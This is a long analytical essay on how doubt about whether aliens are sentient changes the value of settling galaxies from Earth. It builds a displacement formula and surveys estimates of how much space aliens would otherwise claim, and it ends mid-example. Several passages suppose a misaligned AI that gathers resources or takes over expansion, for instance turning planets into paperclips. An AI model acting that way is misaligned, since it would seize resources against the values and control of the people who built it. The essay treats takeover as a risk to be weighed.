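# How Uncertainty About Alien Sentience Changes the Value of Cosmic Expansion From Earth

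## The question and the ideas it needs

Humans, or machines that humans build, may one day settle other galaxies. How much good that would do depends on what would happen in those galaxies otherwise. Some might stay empty forever. Aliens might settle others, and the value of reaching those first depends on what the aliens would have done there and whether they would have felt anything.

Suppose probes from Earth reach two galaxies, and settlers fill both with people who enjoy their lives. Nobody else would ever have come to the first galaxy, but an alien civilization would have arrived in the second a hundred million years later. The settlers therefore add happy lives to the first galaxy, while in the second they replace whatever the aliens would have created. How much that replacement adds depends on what the aliens would have been like, which nobody on Earth knows. If they would have led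 happy lives too, Earth's settlers may have added very little. If they would have been intelligent machines with no inner life, then on one common view the settlers displaced nothing of value.

The probes in this example displace the aliens, although the two sides never meet and the aliens may not have evolved when the probes set out. Displacement here means using resources that others would otherwise have used, whether or not those others exist yet.

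### Feeling and thinking

Sentience is the capacity to feel. A being is sentient, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that being. Intelligence is the capacity to model the world and choose actions that achieve a goal. A navigation app plans a route across a city better than most drivers, and hardly anyone believes it feels annoyed at a wrong turn. A mouse plans badly, but it suffers when it breaks a leg. Humans have plenty of both capacities, so it is easy to mistake one for proof of the other.

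Aliens who cross between galaxies would have to be intelligent, or have built something that is, but that doesn't settle whether they would feel anything. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggested that aliens might be intelligent in the way robots are, without the emotions that people care about, though he thought it moderately likely that intelligent species tend to end up conscious. Even a species that feels may build machines that don't, and those machines may replace their makers long before anything reaches a distant galaxy. We could then infer little about the machines from evidence about the biological species.

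### Why a civilization might expand

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, gave five motives for settling the universe. One group within a civilization may want to expand for religious reasons or out of enthusiasm for space. Another group may want to escape whoever is in charge, and a fast enough ship with a head start can get permanently out of reach. The group in charge may send probes everywhere first to stop both groups. A civilization may also spread so that no single supernova or war can destroy it, or take galaxies just to keep rivals from having them.

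A civilization could settle galaxies for control or defence without anybody living in them. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined "police probes" that sit unobtrusively in a galaxy and do nothing except prevent unauthorized change. Such a galaxy would be closed to everyone else and might contain no experience, even if the probes came from a civilization of sentient beings.

Expansion could also begin by accident. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, drew on an argument from AI research that a very capable AI will tend to gather resources, which help with almost any goal, unless its designers take care to prevent it. A species with no ambitions in space could start a wave of settlement by building such an AI carelessly.

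An old objection, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts, comes from the astronomers Sagan and Newman. They warned that self-copying probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and thought that advanced civilizations might avoid them for that reason. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to arguments of this kind that every group able to launch probes, in every civilization, would have to hold back or be held back. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) similarly argues that one ambitious civilization across hundreds of galaxies is enough to start aggressive expansion. This seems right about motives, but it leaves open how often civilizations arise, and there may be no others to expand.

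### Why machines may do most of the settling

A ship that travels between groups of galaxies must survive millions of years in nearly empty space, then brake and build at its destination. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, judged such journeys particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. They preferred a von Neumann probe, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from the material there. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, they thought 30 grams was a reasonable guess for the self-copying part, with 500 tons as a cautious upper bound.

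Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy in six hours to launch two probes with fusion rockets to every galaxy in range, if each probe carried a 30-gram payload. With 500-ton payloads, it would take about 11,400 years, which is still short by cosmic standards. They named their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design.

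More recent work also emphasizes expansion by machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) calls self-copying probes an obvious way for a civilization to grow. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) distinguishes a species' gradual settlement of inviting worlds, with all its social complications, from the indifferent spread of probes.

Even if machines arrive first, living beings may follow, because a probe that can build factories could presumably also build bodies, or computers that run minds. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that one gram of diamond storage could hold about all the world's data along with the population of Britain, if human brains can run on computers. Whether the probes are sentient is therefore a separate question from whether the beings they build are sentient.

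### How far anyone could get

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. A light signal that leaves Earth today will therefore never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord put that limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are now. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, fewer than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe, and about three more move out of reach each year. In roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way, will remain within reach.

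Ships are slower than light, so they can reach less matter. A craft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light could. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a craft that maintains 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter. Cosmic expansion also slows any craft that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at half the speed of light and left to coast, travel about 4 billion light-years. By Ord's rule, a craft that stopped along the way to re-accelerate would travel about 8 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that coasting probes can reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half light speed and 4.1 billion if launched at 99%.

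All these distances assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. In June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that it is still doing so. But in November, Schilling (2026) described new evidence in *Dark energy could be fading* that the expansion is slowing, with a remote possibility that the universe eventually collapses. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covered the final results of another galaxy survey, which do not quite fit the leading theory. A modest correction would change little, because Ord's analysis leaves only a finite number of galaxies in reach as long as expansion keeps accelerating. If acceleration ended for good and no collapse followed, many more galaxies could come within reach of both aliens and anyone from Earth.

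The remaining limit is other civilizations. Olson modelled two that expand at the same speed, with each galaxy going to whoever arrives first. Suppose the younger one sees the older one just starting out, 3 billion light-years away, and launches at once. By then, the older civilization has been spreading for as long as its light was travelling. If both move at 90% of light speed, the older one has already covered 90% of the distance between them. Olson's formula then leaves the younger civilization about 6% of the volume it would have settled alone. At 60% of light speed it keeps about 27%, and at 30% about 55%. Its final territory is smaller in absolute terms at 90% of light speed than at 60%, so faster ships can leave it worse off.

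Civilizations can compete in this way even if they can never visit each other's homes. Ord noted that the regions two contemporary civilizations can affect overlap whenever the civilizations are less than twice the limiting distance apart, or about 33 billion light-years. Probes from Earth could therefore take galaxies that aliens could otherwise have settled, even if those aliens are much too far away to reach Earth.

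### From wasted stars to displaced aliens

The best-known argument for settling space treats it as unused. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer. That is enough for 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

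For those who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom offered a second count, with ten billion biological humans around each star. That makes 10²³ people at a time and still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second. The two counts differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the larger one counts beings with experiences only if simulated minds have them. So the argument already relied on a view about machine sentience before anyone applied it to machines built by aliens.

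Even with losses on this scale, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He compared expected values, where an expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. (A 50% chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives.) Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to cut its potential drastically and permanently. He estimated that lowering this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures support the same conclusion, because a year's delay shrinks the reachable region by only one part in five billion. This may be why the phrase has changed in meaning. According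 to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, writers now usually use it to mean the losses from failed or flawed expansion rather than from late expansion.

The argument is strongest on the total view, which holds that an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it, with happiness and suffering weighed equally. On that view, a galaxy with two billion happy people is twice as good as one with one billion equally happy people. Bostrom argued that its conclusion also follows from many other views, provided they add up value across people and do not discount it heavily over time. Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway reaches a different conclusion and has some reason to hurry, because people alive today would have to survive long enough to benefit.

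The total view also explains why distant galaxies dominate these calculations. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) observed in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that most of the future's expected value *or disvalue* lies in scenarios where humanity's descendants settle space, because those scenarios contain most of the expected beings.

Bostrom's count also assumes that nobody else would have used the stars. He conceded in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that aliens won't have settled significant parts of it before humans could arrive. Where aliens would have settled, the relevant quantity is counterfactual value, which is the value of an outcome minus the value of what would have happened otherwise. If Earth's settlers would make the second galaxy worth 100 and the aliens would have made it worth 60, settling it adds 40.

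The settlers also may not share human values. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection. For example, an AI built to run a paperclip factory might turn whole planets into paperclips. If a misaligned AI took over expansion from Earth, it could displace as many aliens as humans would have, and perhaps put nothing of value in their place.

Not every moral view counts more life as a gain. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or even absolute priority. Someone with such a view might prefer an empty galaxy to one with a billion happy people and a thousand in torment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warned that expansion, whether by humans or by misaligned AI, could produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

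Aliens became a subject of their own about two decades after Bostrom's footnote about them. In the essay he began in 2011, Tomasik asked what would follow if, without human expansion, aliens would settle Earth's region of the universe. Explicit odds on whether many advanced species are sentient or only a few followed in 2022. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, asked how much human extinction would matter if other civilizations would claim most of the same resources anyway.

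The idea that expansion from Earth costs more the likelier aliens are to be sentient rests on four premises:

1. Others would settle a good part of the region if Earth did not. If they would not, there is nobody to displace.
2. Value requires experience. If it does not, displacing aliens who feel nothing could be a loss as well.
3. Someone can estimate the probability of alien sentience well enough for the number to guide a choice.
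4. The aliens' experiences would be good on balance. If they would mostly be suffering, the effect reverses, and a higher probability of sentience makes displacing them look better.

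## The value of expansion compared with what would happen otherwise

All four premises bear on the counterfactual value of expansion. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed this value informally in 2023, in a passage that Riché quotes. If aliens will settle the galaxy anyway, preventing human extinction changes "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all". Symbols make it easier to see where the probability of alien sentience matters, and that it does not affect one important comparison.

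### Building the formula

One unit of resources, such as the matter and energy in an average galaxy, is worth some amount, e, under human values. If nobody from Earth settles it, its value depends on whether others do, whether their use of it supports substantial experience, and how good that experience is. An empty galaxy counts as zero here. So does a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing, though some people reject this moral assumption.

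Let s be the share of units that others would settle, q the probability that a unit they settle would support substantial experience, and a the average value of a unit that sentient others use. A unit that Earth leaves alone is then worth s × q × a on average. Expansion under human values therefore adds, per unit:

e − s·q·a

The multiplication is only correct if each number is conditional on the one before it. So q is the share of alien-occupied galaxies whose users are sentient, not the fraction of intelligent species that are sentient. If nine species in ten are sentient, but the tenth builds unfeeling probes that take most of the galaxies, q is low. The average a covers sentient users only, so lowering a because the aliens might feel nothing, and then multiplying by a low q, counts the same doubt twice.

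Most of this formula appears in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019), which gives the expected value of the far future, in the letters used above, as V·p·(e − s·a). V is the volume of space that Earth's civilization would get, and p is the probability that it survives long enough to get it. Finnveden's formula includes any doubt about sentience in a. This report makes q a separate factor to formalize arguments that others have made in prose.

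Brauner and Grosse-Holz, for example, suggested that when adding up human and animal welfare, we could weight each animal's welfare by our confidence that it is conscious. They cited an estimate of 80% for cows, so a cow's misery would count 80% as much as if we were certain the cow was conscious. Multiplying a by q does the same for aliens. Riché's list of existing arguments about whether humans would use space better than aliens includes the argument that because humans are sentient, they may be more likely to create a sentient civilization. It also includes the opposing argument that sentient settlers may cause more suffering for the same reason.

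Only the product q·a enters the result, but it helps to estimate q and a separately because two people can agree on the product for different reasons. Someone who thinks aliens probably feel nothing but would use space well if they did might set q = 0.25 and a = 0.6. Someone who is sure they feel but expects their lives to be barely worth living might set q = 1 and a = 0.15. Both products are 0.15, but a discovery about which machines can feel should change only the first person's estimate. Also, q can't fall below zero because it is a probability, whereas a can be negative if the aliens' lives would contain more suffering than happiness.

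### An example

The numbers in this example are made up. Let e = 1, so that other values are relative to what Earth's settlers would achieve under human values. Suppose that sentient aliens would achieve 60% as much value (a = 0.6) and that aliens would otherwise settle 80% of the region (s = 0.8). If the aliens are certainly sentient, expansion from Earth displaces 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.48, for a net gain of 0.52. If the probability that they are sentient is only 25%, the expected loss is 0.12 and the expected net gain is 0.88. If they are certainly not sentient, the net gain is the full 1.

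| | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8, a = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1 |
| s = 0.1, a = 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 1 |
| s = 0.8, a = −0.6 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1 |

The 0.88 is an average and may not match any real outcome. Suppose all the aliens rely on the same kind of machine, which either feels or doesn't. Then expansion adds either 1 or 0.52, and we are 75% confident in the higher figure. Earth's settlers might never learn which figure was right, because they would have arrived before there were any aliens to study.

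### Which way doubt pushes

When a is positive, doubt about alien sentience raises the value of expansion. In the first row of the table, the value nearly doubles as we go from being certain that the aliens are sentient to being certain that they aren't. This is because the settlers displace less value in the second case, while still creating 1 per unit.

If aliens feel nothing, expansion from Earth matters more, but only because every galaxy Earth doesn't reach is then worth nothing. That includes the many galaxies that only aliens could ever reach, so the universe as a whole contains less value. Someone who hopes the universe goes well should therefore hope that the aliens are happy, even though their happiness would make human expansion less important.

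When a is negative, the direction reverses, as in the last row of the table. At q = 0, the sign of a doesn't matter, because nobody is there to be happy or miserable.

Some of the doubt about alien sentience is doubt about machines in general, and Earth's settlers may be machines too. The example holds e at 1 while q falls, which makes sense if the doubt is specifically about aliens. Suppose instead that everyone who settles space will run on computers, and that there is a 25% chance that computers can support experience. Expansion is then worth 0.52 if they can and nothing if they can't, for an average of 0.13. Applying the same 25% only to aliens gave 0.88. So doubt that applies equally to both sides *lowers* the value of expansion in this example. The case is extreme, since people who took the problem seriously might settle space with biological bodies or wait until they knew more. Still,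 an argument that alien machines feel nothing raises the value of expansion only to the extent that it doesn't also apply to the minds Earth would build.

### Why the settlement share limits the effect

Alien sentience can change the value of expansion by at most s × a, the difference between q = 0 and q = 1. This is 0.48 when s = 0.8, but only 0.06 when s = 0.1, where the value ranges from 0.94 to 1. Uncertainty about alien minds therefore makes little difference for someone who thinks Earth is probably alone, but anyone who expects aliens needs to estimate how likely they are to be sentient.

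Finnveden calculated the value of preventing human extinction using a fairly high share, s = 0.64, an estimate that rests on contested reasoning about how common civilizations are. If alien settlement is as good as settlement from Earth, preventing extinction is worth 36% of what it would be worth if displacing aliens lost no value. If alien settlement is half as good, the figure is about 70%. It is also about 70% for someone who gives even odds that aliens are sentient and thinks that, if they are, they would do exactly as well as humans.

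Finnveden doubted that such discounts would change anyone's mind about whether to focus on the long-term future, because estimates of its size already differ by tens of orders of magnitude, and a two-thirds discount would still leave an astronomical number. The discount matters more when we choose between ways of improving the future, because it applies to only some of them.

### Adding the risk of takeover

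So far human values have guided the settlers. Let r be the probability that a misaligned AI directs the expansion instead, and m the value of a unit that it uses. The settled unit is then worth e with probability 1 − r and m with probability r. The others lose the same resources either way, so the displacement term stays as it was:

(1 − r)e + r·m − s·q·a

In the same example, suppose m = 0, as it might be if the AI fills galaxies with unfeeling factories, and r = 0.3. Expansion is then worth 0.22 if the aliens are certainly sentient, 0.58 at q = 0.25, and 0.70 if they are certainly not. Sentience still changes the value by 0.48, but expansion is now worth more than three times as much if the aliens are not sentient as if they are, compared with nearly twice as much before. If the aliens were certainly sentient, expansion would do more harm than good on average once the risk of takeover exceeded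 52%. At q = 0.25, that threshold would be 88%.

Tomasik made a similar calculation years earlier, counting only suffering. He supposed that settlement under human values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by random aliens, and that a rogue AI from Earth would cause as much as the aliens. With no risk of takeover, expansion from Earth would reduce expected suffering if the probability of aliens coming later was above 50%. With a 50% risk of takeover, that threshold rose to 75%. His calculation has the same structure as the formula above, but all its values are negative, and the harm it assigns to the aliens already accounts for their sentience.

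He then added that aliens can lose control of their AI too, and in a second version he assumed that they were as likely to do so as humans. The formula above has no separate symbol for AI takeover among aliens, so q and a have to account for it. If we include a 30% risk of failure for Earth but assume that every alien species gets the future it wants, we bias the comparison in the aliens' favor.

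### Comparing an aligned expansion with a misaligned one

Suppose now that expansion from Earth is going to happen, and the only open question is who directs it. Under human values it is worth e − s·q·a per unit. Under a misaligned AI it is worth m − s·q·a. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(e − s·q·a) − (m − s·q·a) = e − m

and the aliens have disappeared from the comparison. In the example, if they certainly feel, the aligned expansion is worth 0.52 and the misaligned one −0.48. If they certainly feel nothing, the values are 1 and 0. The gap is 1 in both cases. It would also be 1 if the aliens' lives were terrible, or if there were no aliens.

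The aliens lose the same galaxies to both expansions, and it makes no difference to them whether happy people or paperclips fill those galaxies afterwards. Finnveden reached an equivalent result. The gain from improving what Earth's civilization does with each unit of space does not depend on how much of that space it takes from others, unlike the gain from making the civilization likelier to survive.

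Although q drops out of this comparison, it can still affect priorities. Suppose that Earth's civilization has a 50% chance of expanding, and a 30% risk of takeover if it does. One project would raise the chance of expansion by ten percentage points without changing the risk of takeover. Another would lower the risk of takeover by ten percentage points without changing the chance of expansion. The second project is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 per unit whether or not the aliens feel. The first is worth 0.022 if they certainly feel and 0.070 if they certainly don't, so a funder who could afford only one project would choose differently depending on q.

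Finnveden cited work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics as ways to raise the chance of survival, and AI alignment and the spread of good values as ways to raise the value of what follows. Riché argued that the balance should shift toward alignment if two hypotheses hold: that other civilizations would claim most of the resources anyway, and that they would produce about as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would. In the formula, s is then close to 1 and q·a is close to e. Serious doubt about alien sentience counts against the second hypothesis, unless the same doubt applies to the minds that Earth's civilization would build.

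The cancellation also requires the two expansions to cover the same territory. Suppose the misaligned AI would settle only half as much, perhaps because it starts late or doesn't care about distant galaxies. If the aliens certainly feel, its damage halves from −0.48 to −0.24, and the gap narrows from 1 to 0.76. If they feel nothing, the gap stays at 1. The gap widens instead if the aliens feel and the AI would spread further than humans. For a misaligned expansion k times as large as the aligned one, the gap is e − k·m − (1 − k)·s·q·a, and the last term vanishes only when k = 1.

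### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares expansion with a future in which nothing from Earth ever expands, but human extinction might not lead to that future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out that another animal species might build a civilization on Earth and go to space, or that an AI humans lost control of might go there. Anyone who uses the formula to value preventing extinction has to count such successors among the others, with their own chances of arriving, being sentient and doing well.

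It also leaves out delay. In the opening example, the aliens would have reached the second galaxy a hundred million years after Earth's settlers. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so the aliens would have missed roughly 1% of its light, and a should be slightly lower. A delay of several billion years would considerably reduce the loss from displacement, because much of what the settlers used would have gone to waste before anyone else arrived.

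Another simplifying assumption is that value rises in proportion to resources. Finnveden noted that this fails for anyone who cares more about humanity going from no galaxies to 1,000 than from 1,000 to 3,000. For such a person, taking a few galaxies from aliens who have thousands loses little value, while taking the only ones they could ever reach might lose a great deal. Using a single average value a ignores this difference.

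The calculation's most serious omission may be conflict, since it assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the territory without a fight. Finnveden reported disagreement about this assumption. Torres seems to expect most civilizations to attack their neighbours for fear that the neighbours will attack first, while Sandberg has suggested that a defender could destroy everything worth taking, which would remove the incentive to attack. Finnveden estimated that in about 1.7% of the space within Earth's reach, two or more civilizations would eventually arrive if Earth expands, but only one would if it doesn't. That is over a third as much space as Earth's settlers would get to first, so if contested borders tend to produce terrible wars, the effect could be large compared with everything else in the calculation.

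Neighbouring civilizations could also trade. Tomasik expected any two civilizations to gain from bargaining if each values additional control less the more it already has. One example from Finnveden is an alien civilization that experiments on minds without regard for their suffering. Settlers from Earth might offer it something in exchange for using some future equivalent of anaesthesia, which would do some good in galaxies the settlers never control.

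How aliens would treat humanity is harder to predict from their values than it may seem. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, a 2011 scenario analysis, concluded that even aliens who care impartially about everyone might destroy humanity if they expected more of what they value to exist without it. Aliens who value the number or diversity of civilizations might prefer that humanity change its ways and survive. None of these effects shrinks in proportion to q, because a machine that feels nothing can still harm people by starting a war or benefit them by keeping a bargain.

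## How much of the region others would settle

The settlement share, s, limits how much alien sentience can matter, because aliens who would never have come lose nothing if Earth settles the region. Nobody can measure s, so researchers instead estimate how often civilizations that spread between galaxies arise, how fast they travel and when they start. Their two main observations are that a civilization arose on Earth and that no other seems to have got here first. Their estimates of s range from almost none of the region to almost all of it.

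### Nearly empty or nearly full

David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* uses a deliberately simple model in which each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching self-spreading probes, which then move outward at a fixed speed. Suppose launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Probes travelling at 10% of light speed would fill half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

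The filled share is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed and the starting date. If a given launch rate fills half the universe, ten times that rate fills 99.9% of it and a tenth of that rate fills only 7%. Estimates of how often civilizations arise differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so most of them imply that the universe will be either nearly empty or nearly full. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook found the same pattern for the share that civilizations eventually fill. Before any further evidence, then, s = 0.5 is closer to a 50% chance that aliens will fill nearly all of the universe than to a forecast that they will fill half of it.

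### The case for being alone

The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate the number of civilizations, multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor can give a badly misleading estimate. Suppose life begins either on one planet in ten or on one in 10³⁰, with equal odds. The average is about one in twenty, which suggests a crowded galaxy, yet there is a 50% chance that Earth has the only life in the observable universe.

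In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore replaced each guess with a range wide enough to cover the scientific uncertainty. They found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Both figures rise once we take into account that nobody has seen any aliens.

In a 2023 exchange with MacAskill that Riché quotes, Ord said he thought it "more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe", the region that something leaving Earth could still influence, though he found it quite plausible that we are not. Even if we are alone there, s may not be zero, because aliens outside the region who set out now could reach part of it from up to twice as far from Earth as its edge. A sphere of that radius has eight times the region's volume and covers about 36% of the observable universe.

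Another argument that we may be alone comes from the timing of human evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, trace it to the physicist Brandon Carter. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much sooner. It would also be an odd coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts, since biology and stellar physics have little to do with each other. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so almost every planet's star dies before intelligence can evolve, and in the rare exceptions it evolves late. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2021) similarly argued that the timing of evolutionary transitions on Earth suggests intelligent life is rare.

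Carter's explanation requires "hard steps", evolutionary changes so improbable that they would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. Common candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues propose instead that humans may have evolved late because Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex cells, and later for animals, until slow geological changes made it habitable for them. Each could have evolved fairly predictably once conditions allowed. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but if they are right, the late arrival of humans is poor evidence that intelligence is rare.

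Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue more directly against the view that humanity is alone. They argue that humanity's existence should count as evidence, just as a run of heads is evidence about a coin even after the coin has landed. They reject any estimate that gives less than a 5% chance of even one civilization in the observable universe. When they reran part of the 2018 analysis, 26% of the estimates implied fewer than one expected civilization. Applying the 5% cutoff reduced this share to 2.4%.

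That excludes the models in which civilizations are rarest, but it does little to show that s is high. Baak and Snoek calculate that if the expected number of civilizations is exactly one, there is only a 42% chance that anyone else exists, and they count civilizations that send signals, whether or not they settle galaxies. Their rule also treats the observable universe as the whole sample. In a vastly larger universe, some civilization would probably arise however rare civilizations were, and its members would observe that they exist, just as we do.

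### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used hard steps to argue that alien civilizations exist, although hard steps usually appear in arguments that Earth is alone.

If a planet must pass n hard steps, its chance of producing a civilization within time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce one. Small, dim stars can shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future, which makes humanity look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

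They explain this with a deadline for new civilizations to evolve. "Grabby" civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent new civilizations from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can evolve in an empty region, so any that does and wonders why it sees no others must live early.

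The first of the model's three parameters is the number of hard steps. On planets that complete them all, these steps tend to be evenly spaced in time, however hard each one is, so the gaps in Earth's history are a clue to their number. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues used six as their middle value. They set the second parameter, the rate at which grabby civilizations arise, by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for such civilizations to begin. This doesn't require humanity to become grabby.

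The third parameter is expansion speed. If aliens expanded slowly, we would see large altered regions in our sky for ages before they arrived. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so few civilizations see them before they arrive. Since astronomers see no altered regions, Hanson and colleagues inferred that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand very fast.

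"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding alien civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand, they should meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they don't expand, the neighbours they would have stopped at a border would keep going, so s, the share of the region that others would settle, is close to 1. At equal speeds, and ignoring the expansion of space, these neighbours would take about twice as long to reach Earth as to reach that border, so they might not reach the Milky Way for 400 million to 4 billion years.

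The speed estimate is less reliable if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines might spread without visibly changing whole galaxies. If so, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming. Hanson and colleagues also considered this possibility and noted that what we see would then be compatible with neighbours that expand more slowly. Their argument from earliness is more vulnerable to Mills and colleagues' alternative, because without hard steps humanity may not be early.

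### What our own existence tells us

Suppose that either one civilization like ours exists or a thousand do, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), we should favor the second by a thousand to one, because it contains a thousand times as many observers in our position. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both possibilities contain someone like us, so the larger number alone isn't evidence for the second.

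SIA favors crowded universes, but if they are too crowded, aliens would have taken Earth before humans evolved. In Kipping's model, if civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, the number that are still in empty regions is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is largest when the universe is about 63% full, and a universe that full today would soon be much fuller.

Finnveden's earlier estimate of s = 0.64 comes from a more detailed version of this reasoning. Finnveden took a wide range of guesses for the fraction of planets that produce intergalactic civilizations, ruled out most of the high ones because no aliens have reached the Milky Way, and weighted the rest by how many copies of us would exist if each were true. In simulations where everyone travels at 80% of light speed, Earth's settlers would on average find 95% of their reachable region already taken. If Earth's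 settlers never came, others would eventually settle 64% of the remaining 5%. Under other assumptions about planets and travel, that share ranged from about 50% to 80%.

The 64% is an average that gives extra weight to emptier universes, because Earth would get more space in them. At the median estimate of how common civilizations are, Earth would get only 0.5% of its reachable region, and others would settle nearly all of that share if Earth did not.

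Cook built a larger model with eight uncertain parameters, including the number of hard steps and how long planets stay habitable. The choice between two philosophical assumptions, SIA and SSA, affected the results far more than the assumptions about life did. Under SIA, the chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% on both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about life. Under SSA, with civilizations at our stage as the comparison group, it was 64% on the optimistic assumptions, 85% on the middle ones and 92% on the pessimistic ones.

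Cook also disputed the result of Hanson and colleagues, who had implicitly used SSA and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that if there are many hard steps and long-lived planets are habitable, most civilizations should arise on those planets. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is then evidence against that combination of conditions, which is what makes humanity look early. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this holds only without a deadline, because if grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, civilizations on long-lived planets won't have time to arise. He also objected that Cook's starting assumptions favored few hard steps and short-lived planets.

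Hanson seems right that a deadline removes the conflict, but a deadline is only one of several possible explanations for why we appeared when we did. How likely it is depends heavily on whether planets around dim red stars can produce civilizations. When Cook gave long habitable lifetimes a much higher prior probability, the chance of our being alone under SSA fell to about 58%. Astronomical evidence may help settle the question about red stars, but not the dispute over SIA.

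### Why decision theory changes the answer

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché called the claim that others will take most of the resources anyway the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. He framed it as something to assume *when making decisions*, and in March 2025 he used Finnveden's and Cook's results to test it. These are his estimates of s:

| | Using Finnveden's estimates | Using Cook's estimates |
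|---|---|---|
| Counting only our own civilization | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Counting exact copies of us as well | 64% | 84% |

Riché's best guess is 84%, and the conservative estimate is 64%. Both figures use the same astronomy but differ in whether they count the choices of people exactly like us in places we can never reach.

The universe may be so large that it contains another Earth, identical down to the last atom, where a copy of you makes the same decisions you do. Under *causal decision theory*, you consider only what your choice causes, so distant copies don't matter. Under *evidential decision theory*, you consider what you should expect to be true given your choice. If you fund a project to prevent extinction, you should expect your copies to fund it too.

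Suppose two universes are equally likely. The sparse one contains a single Earth, whose settlers would get 100 galaxies that nobody else would reach. The crowded one contains 1,000 identical Earths. Settlers from each would get only 10 galaxies, nine of which others would have settled anyway.

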